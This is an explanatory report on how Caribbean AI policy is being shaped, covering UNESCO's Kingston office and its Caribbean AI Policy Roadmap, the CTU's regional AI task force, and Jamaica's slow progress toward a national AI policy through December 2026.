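# Kingston, Jamaica, and Caribbean AI policy

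## Which bodies shape Caribbean AI policy, and which of them are in Kingston?

Three institutions that have a part in Caribbean policy on artificial intelligence (AI) are in Kingston, the capital of Jamaica. The Caribbean office of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, wrote the Caribbean Artificial Intelligence Policy Roadmap in 2021 and revised it in 2024. Jamaica's government is also in the city, as is the national task force that has advised it on AI since 2023. The University of the West Indies, which the region's governments jointly support, has its oldest campus in the suburb of Mona. Most organisations that work on AI for the whole region are based elsewhere, several of them in Port of Spain, the capital of Trinidad and Tobago.

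Caribbean governments have practical reasons to share this work. Most members of CARICOM (the Caribbean Community), the region's main intergovernmental organisation, have well under a million people. The Caribbean AI Task Force, a panel of officials, academics and executives, argues in its *Final Report* (2026) that no single member is a big enough market to make a multinational company keep data in the country or open its algorithms to a local audit. Most members also lack the technical staff, money and computing power to run a full system of AI oversight alone. Some faults in AI products also affect the whole region. Speech and language models, for example, perform worse on Caribbean English and the Creoles than on the dialects their makers built them around, and a country of 100,000 people is badly placed to test for that by itself. According to CARICOM (2026), Dickon Mitchell, the prime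 minister of Grenada, told the community's technology ministers in June that no member state could manage the digital transition alone.

### The UNESCO office and its limits

UNESCO's office in Kingston is a cluster office, meaning a field office that serves a group of countries. The cluster office dates from January 2002, when UNESCO reorganised its field offices, according to JNC-UNESCO's *UNESCO Office in Kingston*, a page by Jamaica's national commission for the agency. The page gives an older count of 13 member states and six associate members. OceanExpert's *UNESCO Office*, an entry in a directory of marine scientists and institutions, counts twenty, all English- or Dutch-speaking "small island developing states", a UN category that also includes mainland countries such as Belize.

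The twenty countries and territories differ in constitutional status. Jamaica, Barbados and Belize are sovereign states and full members of UNESCO. Anguilla, the British Virgin Islands and the Cayman Islands are British overseas territories, while Aruba and Curaçao are self-governing countries within the Kingdom of the Netherlands. UNESCO admits such places as associate members because they do not conduct their own foreign relations. The office covers only the English- and Dutch-speaking Caribbean, so its "Caribbean" policy documents are not written for Cuba, the Dominican Republic or Haiti, the most populous member of CARICOM.

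Within that area the office can bring people together, advise ministries, train officials and publish, but it cannot bind a government. A ministry that sends people to a UNESCO consultation has no obligation to act on it, and a cabinet can welcome the Roadmap without implementing it. AI is also one of many subjects for the staff, whose programmes include education, the natural sciences and culture.

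The office's standing on AI rests on the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (the UNESCO Recommendation), which all 193 UNESCO member states adopted in November 2021. It starts from human rights and dignity, sets out principles such as transparency, fairness and human oversight, and rules out AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. UNESCO asks governments to report on what they have done about it, but it is not a treaty, and no court or regulator enforces it. It is politically useful to a small office because every sovereign state in the Kingston remit has already endorsed the principles, so the office can start by discussing with a ministry how to apply them.

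UNESCO followed the Recommendation with two tools. The Readiness Assessment Methodology (the Readiness Assessment) is a structured study of one country's laws, institutions, economy, education and infrastructure, and it produces a report on how prepared the country is to use and govern AI. The Ethical Impact Assessment covers a single AI system. A public body that plans to buy or build the system answers questions about whom it could harm and how to prevent that. According to the Caribbean AI Task Force, Jamaica and Antigua and Barbuda had completed a Readiness Assessment by early 2026, and Trinidad and Tobago had one under way. The Task Force's account is inconsistent about Suriname, since one passage counts it among the active countries but a table a few pages later lists nothing for it.

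### Port of Spain, Georgetown and beyond

The UN Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean (ECLAC) has its Caribbean headquarters in Port of Spain and contributes to AI policy mainly through research. In 2024 its economists published a review of AI readiness in sixteen Caribbean countries, using scores from Oxford Insights, a British consultancy that rates governments from 0 to 100. The countries averaged about 51 for data and infrastructure, 33 for government readiness and 28 for the technology sector. All but the Dominican Republic scored zero for "vision", which measures whether the government has set out a national AI strategy. A zero means that there is no strategy document, and is little evidence of what officials know or do. Still, the averages suggest that the region's data and infrastructure are stronger than the institutions that would have to supervise AI, and the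 CTU task force based its own diagnosis on them.

CARICOM has its secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana. Its fifteen member states could agree a common set of AI rules but have not yet done so. They do have two broader initiatives: a strategic framework for digital resilience for 2025–2030 and a long-running plan for a "Single ICT Space", or one regional market for information and communications technology. CARICOM also has a regional AI programme for 2026–2030 with the UN Development Programme.

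Funding comes from elsewhere. CAF, the development bank of Latin America and the Caribbean, presented its own AI roadmap at the University of the West Indies' Five Islands campus in Antigua. The region thus has two roadmaps, one from UNESCO and one from CAF. CAF lends money, which UNESCO's office does not.

UNESCO has an office in Kingston, but some of its AI work in the region takes place elsewhere. In October 2023, twenty Latin American and Caribbean states signed a declaration on AI in Santiago, Chile. Six of them were Caribbean, and four of those belong to CARICOM: Jamaica, Saint Lucia, St Vincent and the Grenadines, and Suriname. A second declaration followed in Montevideo in 2024. UNESCO's *Latin America and the Caribbean Consolidate a Regional Roadmap* (2026) reports that member states meeting in Santo Domingo agreed on priorities for 2026 and 2027. Jamaica is part of this process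 because it signed the Santiago declaration, but most of the countries that the Kingston office serves did not sign it.

### The CTU task force

The most direct attempt at a common Caribbean policy came from the Caribbean Telecommunications Union (CTU), an intergovernmental body in Port of Spain. Its highest decision-making body, the General Conference of Ministers responsible for telecommunications and digital development, resolved at its 31st session to set up a Caribbean AI Task Force, which is separate from Jamaica's national one. Ministers gave the task force a year to write harmonised policy recommendations and to organise a regional forum on AI in 2026. The CTU's *CTU Launches Caribbean AI Task Force* (2025) announced the start of work from Port of Spain on 18 July 2025. Guyana Times' *Caribbean AI Task Force launched to guide ethical, inclusive AI development* lists four aims, the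 first of which is to align the countries' AI policies and regulations so that firms face predictable law and systems can work across borders.

The task force said it had more than 35 members, and its final report lists 37. They include telecommunications regulators, civil servants from Guyana, Grenada and the Virgin Islands, three people from CARICOM, a vice president of IBM and an official of the International Telecommunication Union. Craig Ramlal, who heads the University of the West Indies' AI Innovation Centre, was the chair, and Christopher Reckord, who also chairs Jamaica's task force, was the vice chair. Our Today's *Four Jamaicans appointed to Caribbean AI Task Force* (2025) named the other Jamaicans as Sean Thorpe, a dean at the University of Technology; Cordel Green, who runs the broadcasting regulator; and Deidre Cousins, chief information officer of the company GraceKennedy.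 Jamaica was therefore well represented, but no member is listed under UNESCO, which has an office in Kingston.

The interim version of the Caribbean AI Task Force's recommendations, *Toward Harmonized AI Policies and Recommendations for the Caribbean* (2025), came out in Port of Spain in December 2025. The Caribbean Telecommunications Union (CTU) presented it as a basis for consultation and promised a detailed implementation roadmap. The task force then took comments at conferences and seminars and in writing. It says the interim text helped shape CARICOM's programme with the UN Development Programme and an ECLAC agenda for small island states. The final version appeared at the first Caribbean AI Forum on 23 and 24 July 2026. The University of the West Indies and the CTU hosted the forum together (University of the West Indies, 2026) at St Augustine, the university's Trinidad campus, not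 at its Mona campus in Kingston.

Press accounts of the launch differed on whether the region now had an AI framework. Trinidad and Tobago Guardian's *Caribbean launches regional AI framework to guide digital future* described the report as the Caribbean's first. Jamaica Gleaner's *Caribbean charts united course for artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the CTU was stressing the need for one, which is more accurate because the report is advice. It has seven pillars, each with one main recommendation.

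| Pillar | What the task force recommends |
|---|---|
| Data, infrastructure and computing | Align data-protection law; study shared computing spread over several sites; build it to withstand storms |
| Governance, ethics and standards | Agree a CARICOM framework on the basis of the UNESCO Recommendation |
| Economy and innovation | Help small firms adopt AI first, then fund a staged path from university research to products |
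| Talent and skills | Teach basic AI literacy widely, with smaller tiers for practitioners and researchers |
| Public sector | Begin with low-risk services and use procurement rules to try out the standards |
| Disasters and climate | Study a regional early-warning system that uses AI, under the Caribbean's disaster agency |
| Regional leadership and trade | Send one coordinated CARICOM position to UN talks on AI |

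The governance pillar is the most specific. CARICOM would set minimum standards for algorithmic transparency, risk classification and government purchases of AI, and each state would adapt them to its own capacity. Before a public body used an AI system, the system would have to be tested across Caribbean languages, dialects and population groups. The task force wants an existing regional body to oversee all this, because it reasons that policy lasts longest in institutions that outlive governments, but it does not choose one.

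Common rules would also need some consistency in privacy law, which is uneven across the region. Eleven of the fifteen CARICOM members have passed data-protection legislation, but only The Bahamas has a long-established regulator. Barbados and Jamaica have brought modern acts into force and appointed commissioners. St Vincent and the Grenadines passed a privacy act in 2003 but has never brought it into force.

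The Caribbean AI Task Force bases its recommendations on four gaps, a scheme it adapted from a UN advisory body on AI. The representation gap is the absence of Caribbean states from the forums that write AI rules, and the research gap is that their research seldom becomes a product. The other two bear more closely on regional policy. One is coordination, where CARICOM is the only bloc in the task force's table with no collective AI instrument of any kind. The task force also asserts that CARICOM is the only regional bloc of comparable standing without a binding one, but its table contradicts this. Only two of the ten instruments listed for other groupings are binding, the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention. The African Union has a strategy, and the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN has voluntary guidance.

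The implementation gap is the distance between announcing a policy and carrying it out. As of early 2026, no CARICOM member had a standalone national AI strategy in force. The task force found that regional commitments usually lacked a budget, a responsible institution, a sequence of steps and monitoring, but its own report has no costed plan. The task force's members left design, costing and sequencing to the national and regional bodies that would do the work, because they thought a panel should not substitute its judgement for theirs. This was reasonable for a group with a one-year life and no money to spend. As a result, however, the detailed implementation roadmap that the CTU promised in December 2025 is still largely unwritten, and the seven recommendations are vulnerable to the same weakness the task force identified in regional commitments.

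The task force treats UNESCO's Roadmap as groundwork. Its members list the Roadmap first among the earlier studies on which their report draws, and note that UNESCO consulted more than 1,000 stakeholders for it. In the chapter on the state of the region, they write that the Roadmap and their own task force "create the basis for a harmonised Caribbean approach". But they don't cite the Roadmap in their recommendations. There they cite the UNESCO Recommendation, as the foundation for a CARICOM framework, and the Readiness Assessment, which they want more countries to undertake. They chose the Recommendation, a global text, to avoid repeating work on principles that governments had already settled. UNESCO would therefore have considerable influence on the proposed framework, but chiefly through the Recommendation, which 193 countries adopted, and only indirectly through the Roadmap, which its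 Kingston office wrote.

### Ministers and the final report

The recommendations went next to the ministers who had asked for them. The Caribbean Telecommunications Union's *CTU ICT Week 2026*, the programme for its annual meeting in Cayenne, French Guiana, scheduled Ramlal for a ten-minute presentation of the task force's work to a joint session of officials and ministers on 22 September. The General Conference of Ministers met behind closed doors the next day, after the task force's mandate had expired. NBC Radio SVG's *Minister Jackson elected to serve as Caribbean Telecommunications Union Vice-President* (2026) reported that Konris Maynard of St Kitts and Nevis was elected the union's president. He succeeded Dominic Smith, Trinidad and Tobago's minister of public administration and artificial intelligence. The broadcaster's account does not mention the AI report, so it does not show whether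 the conference endorsed any of the seven recommendations or assigned them to an institution.

Two months later Barbados hosted UN Secretary-General António Guterres at a Special Summit on AI Safety. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), the summit closed in Bridgetown on 23 November with a call for governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of graphics processors, the chips on which AI models run, to give every country a basic level of computing power. In July the CTU task force had asked regional institutions to study a similar proposal for shared computing infrastructure spread across the region.

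## How was UNESCO's Caribbean AI roadmap made, and what does it recommend?

The Broadcasting Commission of Jamaica, which regulates radio and television, started the Roadmap that UNESCO publishes. In 2020 it began work on a regional AI policy with UNESCO's Kingston office, under the name Caribbean AI Initiative. They ran the initiative within UNESCO's Information for All Programme, through which governments cooperate on access to information. Cordel Green, the commission's head, is also vice-chair of that programme, according to the author's note to Green (2025), a newspaper column.

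The partners consulted online during the pandemic. UNESCO's *An A.I. Policy Roadmap for the Caribbean*, a slide presentation from 2023, dates the consultations from December 2020 to April 2021. Erica Simmons, Paula Isturiz Cavero and Paul Hector, writing for UNESCO in ECLAC's magazine *FOCUS* at the end of 2023, extend the period to September 2021, the month of the first Roadmap. They list companies, governments, academics, non-governmental organisations and the general public as participants, and say the process specifically included women, young people and people with disabilities. UNESCO's accounts mention no negotiation between states over the Roadmap's wording.

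Simmons and A. Davis wrote both the 2021 text and its revision. Simmons, a UNESCO consultant with 25 years in the software industry, chaired the Jamaican branch of IEEE, the engineers' institute, from 2020 to 2022. These details come from Simmons and Hector's *An A.I. Policy Roadmap for the Caribbean*, a 2024 slide presentation with the same title as the one from 2023.

UNESCO gave several reasons for revising the Roadmap so soon. The first version predated ChatGPT, the UNESCO Recommendation and the European Union's AI Act, and Caribbean governments had since put digital technology into their development plans. According to the UNESCO article in ECLAC's magazine, UNESCO also wanted to involve more people so that the region would fully own the result, which suggests that it thought the first round had been too narrow. The date of the revision is unclear. The article dates the update to early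 2023 and Green repeats that year, but UNESCO was still circulating a draft in 2024.

### The survey

The main new consultation was an online questionnaire. UNESCO posted a public link and invited "Caribbean stakeholders" to respond by 3 November 2023. The deadline was evidently loose, because the UNESCO article in ECLAC's magazine included the same link and mentioned an announcement OpenAI made on 6 November. Simmons and Hector were again asking audiences to take a survey in 2024.

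They reported five results:

- 98% saw a need for more public education and awareness about AI.
- 91% did not know of any existing regional regulations or policies on AI.
- 79% believed AI could bring the Caribbean significant opportunities.
- 68% thought the region lacked sufficient legal frameworks to govern AI.
- 67% were aware of potential risks.

UNESCO's *Caribbean Artificial Intelligence Policy Roadmap*, slides for an ECLAC expert meeting in September 2024, repeats the percentages. Neither presentation gives the number of respondents, their countries or their occupations. The number of respondents matters because, if UNESCO had drawn 50 people at random, a result of 68% would be compatible with a true figure from about 55% to 81%. With 500 people, the range would narrow to about 64% to 72%.

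UNESCO did not choose its survey respondents at random, and a larger sample would not fix that. An open link reaches people who follow UN agencies or belong to the right mailing lists, and those who care about AI are more likely to finish the form. UNESCO can use such a survey to collect concerns and suggestions from interested people, but not to estimate what share of the Caribbean public holds a view or whether Barbadians differ from Surinamese. UNESCO's separate needs assessment for small island states is easier to interpret. According to ECLAC's *The Caribbean and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 28 countries and territories took part in it, 13 of them Caribbean.

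Some of the percentages are still informative. Respondents who did not know of regional AI rules were largely right, since CARICOM had none. But the first Roadmap had been public for two years, and people who answer a UNESCO survey on AI are more likely than most to have heard of it. The 91% is therefore modest evidence that the 2021 text was not widely known. The majority who found the law insufficient had some grounds, since ECLAC's *Strengthening the artificial intelligence readiness of the Caribbean* (2025) reported that no Caribbean state had yet adopted a national AI law. The 98% for public education is the least useful result, because hardly anyone opposes education and the question mentioned no trade-off.

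Later accounts give a larger figure for the whole consultation. *Safeguarding Caribbean Culture and Sovereignty in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Inniss, 2026) reports over 1,000 institutions and individuals in 20 countries, and the CTU task force also used the figure of 1,000. This figure mixes organisations with individuals and does not separate people who filled in a form from people who attended a meeting, so it is not the survey's sample size.

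### A late launch, and town halls after it

UNESCO planned to launch the revised Roadmap on 28 September 2024, the International Day for Universal Access to Information, but did not launch it then. ECLAC's month-by-month account of the year, written soon afterwards, dates the launch to November and mentions the Roadmap in September only as a topic at ECLAC's own expert meeting. Inniss dates the document to December 2024, perhaps because it was published after the launch.

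The delay changed the purpose of the town halls. The plan Simmons and Hector presented included four in September 2024, before the launch, for government, industry, civil society and young people. UNESCO held three, in spring 2025. By then the text had been public for about five months, so participants could discuss how to apply it but could no longer change it. Conversational Leadership, the website of the consultant who ran the meetings, describes them as support for the Roadmap's "rollout" and lists none for young people.

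Each two-hour town hall took place online, although the United Nations' event listing, *Caribbean AI Policy Roadmap Townhalls* (2025), gives a room in Kingston as the venue for the first.

| Date | Invited | Topics set in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April 2025 | Civil society and intergovernmental bodies, including grassroots groups, educators and activists | Jobs, privacy, education, misinformation, social justice |
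| 30 April 2025 | Industry and the private sector | Finance, healthcare, outsourcing, tourism, creative industries |
| 14 May 2025 | Government officials and policy advocates | AI for social good, human rights, democracy, inclusion |

The facilitator gave a short introduction, showed a video and interviewed an expert in front of the audience. Participants then split into groups of four or five to discuss the risks and opportunities of AI where they lived, and came back together to share what they had discussed. This format suits people who know little about AI and might not speak in a large meeting, but it is less suited to producing a record. The account by Conversational Leadership covers the invitations, the topics and the format, but not what participants raised, how many came or which countries they represented.

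### The four pillars

The revised Roadmap groups its proposals into four pillars. *Artificial intelligence readiness in the Caribbean* (Alexander, Døhl Diouf and Wooding, 2024), ECLAC's review of the region, summarises the aim of each.

Under **Governance and transformation**, the Roadmap recommends that policymakers set up robust frameworks to limit the risks of AI. Its most definite proposal is for regional rules, which UNESCO described in November 2024 as regulatory frameworks that deal with ethical concerns and fit local needs. To create them, national governments would have to agree through CARICOM or a similar body.

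**Upskilling and education** aims to give citizens the skills to take part in an economy that uses AI. The slides for the September 2024 meeting recommend training for marginalised groups and support for people who lose work to AI, partly to deter crime. They give no evidence that displacement leads to crime, but there is evidence to support the concern about jobs. The Caribbean AI Task Force counts about 60,000 jobs in Jamaica's outsourcing industry, many of them in customer service and routine administration. It also cites research by the International Labour Organization and the World Bank, which found that 2–5% of jobs in the Latin American and Caribbean countries studied were at risk of full automation and that AI could make another 8–14% more productive. A training programme would need to meet the different needs of workers in both groups.

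**Culture and creativity** seeks to protect and promote Caribbean heritage while using AI's potential for innovation. These aims can conflict. A digital archive of calypso recordings helps to preserve them, but a foreign company could also use it to train a music generator. One way to handle this is for communities to keep authority over their language data, a lesson the Caribbean AI Task Force draws from Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that built language technology from 30 years of archive recordings. Pricing licences would be harder. Inniss notes that, as of 2022, only Jamaica, Trinidad and Tobago, Grenada and St Lucia were formally measuring their creative industries.

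**Resiliency and sustainability** is the broadest of the four. Alexander and colleagues summarize it as how societies adapt to AI through training and cooperation between different groups. UNESCO's September 2024 slides also list disaster preparedness and climate resilience among AI's possible contributions to the region, which is closer to what most Caribbean officials mean by "resiliency."

### Seven starting actions

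Simmons and Hector turned the pillars into seven initial actions. Their list doesn't include responsible bodies, deadlines or budgets, so the middle column below shows who holds the relevant powers.

| Starting action | Who would have to act | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Assess current AI landscapes | Ministries, statistical offices, researchers | Alexander and colleagues reviewed the region in 2024 |
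| Establish a Caribbean AI strategy | CARICOM governments together | The Caribbean AI Task Force found no CARICOM instrument on AI |
| Develop ethical and regulatory frameworks | Cabinets and parliaments | ECLAC found no national AI law in August 2025 |
| Promote research, innovation and centres of excellence | Universities, with public or donor money | The University of the West Indies is developing AI4SIDS, a platform for climate resilience |
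| Improve data strategies, data governance and privacy | Parliaments and data-protection regulators | Most CARICOM members have a data-protection law, but few have an established regulator |
| Start AI literacy campaigns and training | Education ministries, with UNESCO | UNESCO has trained teachers in Jamaica |
| Conduct the Readiness Assessment | Governments, with UNESCO | Jamaica and Antigua and Barbuda have completed it |

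Some of this work would have gone ahead without the Roadmap, since Caribbean parliaments were passing privacy laws before 2021 and ECLAC did its own research. Progress has been clearest on actions that UNESCO can take part in directly, by running an assessment or a course, and smallest on those that depend on a collective political decision.

The action on privacy is a single line, but putting it into practice involves a lot. According to Alexander and colleagues, data-protection law in Barbados and Jamaica includes a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing. People may also find out that such a system exists and what logic it follows. A social services ministry that wanted to use AI to screen benefit applications would therefore need a person with real authority over the decision, and a system whose workings it could explain to an applicant it turned down.

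To extend that protection to another country, a minister would first need cabinet approval for a bill. Government lawyers would draft it and parliament would have to pass it. The government would then have to bring the act into force, appoint a regulator and give it the power to demand documents and order a ministry to stop. The process can stall at any of these points, as it did in St Vincent and the Grenadines. Alexander and colleagues counted twelve Caribbean countries with data-protection or privacy legislation in force or in draft, but some of the region's digital laws were more than 20 years old and others had been in draft for several years.

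UNESCO could advise the drafters and CARICOM could give them a model law, which would save a small legal department much of the work, but neither could pass the act. A regulator also needs lawyers and technical staff every year. A development bank or donor might pay to set up the office, but the national budget would have to fund it after the project ended. In a British territory such as Anguilla, the local legislature would also have to act under a different constitution. One of the seven actions would therefore require a separate political decision and permanent funding in each place that lacks a working law.

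### The office's training work

The Kingston office can teach people to use AI without waiting for legislation, and it has done a fair amount of this. The training covers skills and principles the office has already chosen, and is separate from the Roadmap consultations, which it holds to learn what a policy should contain.

Its largest reported event was a workshop for Jamaican teachers in Montego Bay on 10 October 2025. Our Today's *UNESCO and Jamaica Teaching Council launch first workshop for teachers on AI* (2025) put attendance at over 400 teachers, school leaders and others in education. A second workshop was due in Kingston a week later. Participants practised using AI to plan lessons, assess students and manage classrooms, based on UNESCO's competency framework for teachers. The European Union and Spain paid for the programme. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the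 UN Development Coordination Office, gives the same figure for the whole of October, so it is unclear how many people the Kingston session added.

The office has also worked with people from other countries it covers. After Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica at the end of October 2025, it began a regional programme that trained journalists and other media workers to use AI in disaster reporting and checking false information. A regional workshop in Kingston on AI, gender equality and women's online safety drew more than 50 people from governments, civil society and youth organisations, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO promotes safe AI use and gender equality in Caribbean workshop*. They discussed harassment, impersonation and the abuse of intimate images, and how deepfakes can make these worse.

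These events fit the Roadmap's emphasis on skills, and teachers can pass on what they learn to many students. The published accounts cover attendance but not whether participants changed how they worked afterwards. The teachers also came only from Jamaica, one of 20 countries and territories the office serves.

### Who uses the Roadmap

Regional organisations regularly cite the Roadmap. ECLAC treats it as the main example of AI policy work at the Caribbean level. The Caribbean Telecommunications Union (CTU) listed it first among the region's AI policy efforts in slides from 2024, and Guyana Times named it among the developments that gave the CTU task force its momentum. The CARICOM leaflet *Five Insights on Artificial Intelligence AI in Education* cites the Roadmap's pillar on upskilling. Green calls it a "valuable regional resource", but is not an independent judge, as head of the commission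 that started the project.

Green was also a member of Jamaica's National AI Task Force, whose *National Artificial Intelligence Task Force Policy Recommendations* (2025) lists an academic from the university's Mona campus as another member. The people who advised Jamaica's government therefore included someone who knew the Roadmap well and could have drawn on it, but Green's membership alone does not establish that the Roadmap shaped their advice.

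There is much less evidence that governments have acted on the Roadmap. In August 2025 ECLAC counted only one Caribbean country with a national AI strategy, evidently the Dominican Republic, which the Kingston office does not cover. In early 2026 the Caribbean AI Task Force reported that Trinidad and Tobago and The Bahamas were developing strategies and that Jamaica had published a policy direction, but it had no report of any strategy work in ten of CARICOM's fifteen members. In July, nearly five years after UNESCO's first Roadmap, the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian called the CTU task force's report the region's first AI framework.

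The Roadmap also competes with one from the development bank CAF. UWI reported that CAF's roadmap covers policy, infrastructure, the public sector, talent and responsible governance. Both roadmaps address skills and governance, but UNESCO's has a separate pillar for culture and CAF's has one for infrastructure, so a finance ministry looking for computing capacity has an obvious reason to start with CAF's.

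The sharpest criticism comes from Abiola Inniss, a specialist in digital policy and intellectual property. In a brief addressed to CARICOM's leaders, Inniss describes an "Execution Gap" between what Caribbean governments endorse and what they can enforce. As the main example, Inniss argues that AI companies train their models on Caribbean music, folklore and Creole speech without permission or payment, and that a pillar on creativity does nothing to stop them. The CTU task force identified much the same problem, which it called an "implementation gap".

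In the brief, Inniss urges CARICOM to use the Roadmap as the baseline for drafting laws, because so many people have already contributed to it, and to produce a model AI bill within a year. Consultation on that scale would give the drafters some protection from political criticism, but they would still have to decide most of the legal substance themselves, including which uses of a recording need a licence, who may grant one on behalf of a community, and what penalty a foreign company would face for ignoring the rule.

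## How far has Jamaica got towards a national AI policy?

Jamaica is further along than most CARICOM members, but as of 5 December 2026 it had no national AI policy. It has a set of recommendations from 2024, a completed Readiness Assessment and a task force assigned to draft a policy. The draft was due by 19 November, but none has appeared publicly.

### The first task force

Dana Morris Dixon, a government senator, told Jamaica's upper house on 14 July 2023 that the government would set up an AI task force. McKenzie (2023), in *Government to establish ‘AI Taskforce’*, reported that the group would study how far Jamaica had adopted AI and what the obstacles were, to inform a national policy. The government set it up in August under the Office of the Prime Minister, with Christopher Reckord of the Private Sector Organisation of Jamaica as chair. Its 17 members included the heads of the local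 AI company StarApple AI and the outsourcing firm itel, the president of the state investment agency and two academics from Mona. No trade union was represented, although the task force later listed the loss of routine jobs among the threats from AI.

Morris Dixon, by then the minister for digital transformation, received the finished report in mid-September 2024. She intended to take it to Cabinet before sharing the details, according to Old Harbour News' *Jamaica discussing national AI policy* (2024). The report became public in February 2025, by which time Cabinet had begun to review the recommendations, according to the Office of the Prime Minister's *National AI Task Force Report Published*. ICT Pulse, a Caribbean technology website that interviewed Reckord about the report, pointed out that the report was not an approved policy and that the government still had to choose which parts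 to adopt.

The task force used UNESCO's Roadmap as background. In its report, available on the Office of the Prime Minister's website, it calls the Roadmap a valuable source of regional context and cites the 2021 text because UNESCO had not yet launched the revision. The task force asks the government to implement a different UNESCO document, the Recommendation, which the CTU task force later chose as its foundation.

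### Nine policy areas

The task force sorted its proposals into nine areas and three periods. The table gives the most specific proposals in each.

| Policy area | Years 1–3 | Years 4–6 | Years 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation and economic growth | Bring organisations that would pay for AI tools together with developers who can build them | Grants and tax breaks for private investment in AI | Industrial policies to make Jamaica a regional AI hub by 2035 |
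| Education and workforce | AI and coding at every level of the curriculum; teacher training | Vocational courses in AI | Centres of excellence with global technology companies |
| Public awareness | A programme on digital media and information literacy | Public consultations and town halls | None |
| Infrastructure | Better broadband in underserved areas; incentives for developers to use cloud AI services | National AI data centres, with international partners | A national data management policy |
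| International cooperation | Join global AI organisations | Agreements with leading AI nations | Host AI summits |
| Law and regulation | Interim guidelines on ethics and privacy | Rules on liability, bias and transparency | A national AI regulator |
| Government and industry | A committee to oversee and carry out the policy | Joint projects in healthcare, finance and agriculture | None |
| Ethics | Implement the UNESCO Recommendation | An independent body to monitor AI and deal with breaches | Ethical requirements in all AI regulation |
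| A single national framework | Name the priority sectors | Pilot projects | Common technical standards |

The task force describes its recommendations as specific, measurable and time-bound, but they have no budgets, and the action plan does not assign them to ministries. The plan also has no start date. If it is counted from September 2024, the first period would end in September 2027. *AI debate, transparency* (2026), a Jamaica Gleaner editorial, called the recommendations sweeping and said they did not amount to a programme of action. That criticism is fair, though the task force's job was to prepare for a policy, and a government would normally decide who pays in the policy itself.

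Some of the sequencing is hard to defend. The task force calls good data a key component of AI systems, yet would leave the national data management policy until after the country has built its data centres. The regulator and the independent ethics body would start work years apart, despite having many of the same duties. The task force also wants government software to be open source, for the public good, while attracting private capital by giving early corporate backers privileged access. These aims are compatible if the privilege is only earlier access, but the report leaves this unclear.

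The members were more careful about infrastructure. They wanted faster internet, data centres and cloud services, but noted that not every AI project needs all of these at once, and warned that the costs of energy and cloud use "can be crippling if not managed well". A small firm that rents a model over the internet needs no data centre, but its cloud bill grows as customers use the product more, while a data centre operator has to pay for power even when there are no customers. The task force put broadband and cheaper cloud access in the first three years and data centres in the next three. It also listed environmental damage among the challenges.

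### The 2026 mandate and its deadlines

The task force spent part of 2025 leading the Readiness Assessment. Policy work restarted under Andrew Wheatley, the minister responsible for science and technology. The Office of the Prime Minister's *Minister Wheatley Convenes First Meeting of Reconstituted National AI Task Force* (2026) records that Cabinet had decided to speed up the national AI programme and that the new 23-member task force first met on 19 February 2026. Reckord stayed on as chair. Cordel Green, the broadcasting regulator who had helped start UNESCO's Roadmap, and Trevor Forrest, now Wheatley's senior adviser, also returned.

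Wheatley asked the task force for a draft national policy, ready to implement, within six to nine months and, in parallel, a draft legislative framework within twelve months. For the framework, the task force would review existing laws, identify gaps and propose a regular cycle of further reviews. It was also to hold national consultations, interviews and focus groups, and then workshops to check its conclusions with the people affected.

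Drafting seems to have started slowly. On 1 April, six weeks into the allotted time, UNESCO handed over the Readiness Assessment at Jamaica House, and the Office of the Prime Minister reported that Wheatley had confirmed the government was "moving forward" with the drafting. *AI governance loading* (Osbourne, 2026) likewise described Jamaica as moving to draft its first comprehensive policy.

In August, Reckord promised a consultation website by 11 September to collect public comments before the task force finalised the framework, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *New AI platform launches as Ja prepares public debate on AI rules* (2026). In October he said consultations would begin within a month, according to the Gleaner's *AI creating workforce and 'businesses of one'* (2026). That article also described the task force as starting its "third iteration", but did not explain what had changed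 since February.

| Commitment | Due | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Draft national policy | 19 August to 19 November 2026 | No published draft |
| Consultation website | 11 September 2026 | No report of a launch |
| Public consultations | Mid-November 2026 | No report that they have opened |
| Draft legislative framework | 19 February 2027 | Not yet due |

The absence of a report is weaker evidence of delay than an official admission would be, but other events also suggest a delay. In mid-October, five weeks before the final deadline, the task force was still drafting. On 16 November the opposition demanded that a policy go to Parliament, and on 19 November the Gleaner's editorial board asked for public hearings to begin. An unpublished draft may exist, because Wheatley told the task force to deliver one and did not promise to publish it. If so, the task force wrote it without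 the national consultations it had been told to hold.

Speaking in October at the University of Technology in Kingston, Reckord described a fairly modest purpose for the policy. He said it was not meant to dictate how a business improves its productivity. He wanted government to provide "a guardrail", keep Jamaicans and their data safe, invest in skills and infrastructure, and otherwise leave room for people who make things. Businesses are already going ahead with AI. ChatGPT was the third most visited website in Jamaica in September, and the local company Crimson Tide AI launched a rival, OpenJM, partly because its founder worried about how much Jamaican data goes overseas.

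This leaves the hardest legal questions open. The 2024 report proposed rules on who is liable when an AI system makes a mistake, and eventually a regulator to enforce standards. Such rules would constrain some business decisions. A bank that used AI to refuse loans, for instance, might have to explain its refusals and compensate people it wrongly turned down. Whether Reckord's approach covers such duties will depend largely on the legislative framework due in February.

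### Training ahead of the rules

The government has moved faster on training. In May 2026 Wheatley gave the task force two weeks to write a recommendation to Cabinet on AI literacy in the public service. The Office of the Prime Minister's *Minister Wheatley Issues Urgent Directive to National AI Task Force* explains that several government bodies had already begun to use or experiment with AI, in some cases before they had safeguards.

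Besides technical skills, Wheatley wanted officials to learn what AI can and cannot do, which uses are inappropriate, how to protect personal data, and who remains responsible for a decision made with the help of software. The minister also asked for rules for ministries and agencies to follow until the national policy was ready, and for advice on whether the Management Institute for National Development, the civil service's training college, should teach the course.

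The interim rules are the more urgent part, because an official who pastes a citizen's file into a public chatbot may immediately expose it to a foreign company, and a course later in the year cannot undo that. But the task force's answer is not public. In September, the Gleaner's editorial board was still asking Wheatley, in *Regulating AI* (2026), to publish the guidance that Cabinet had received since the directive.

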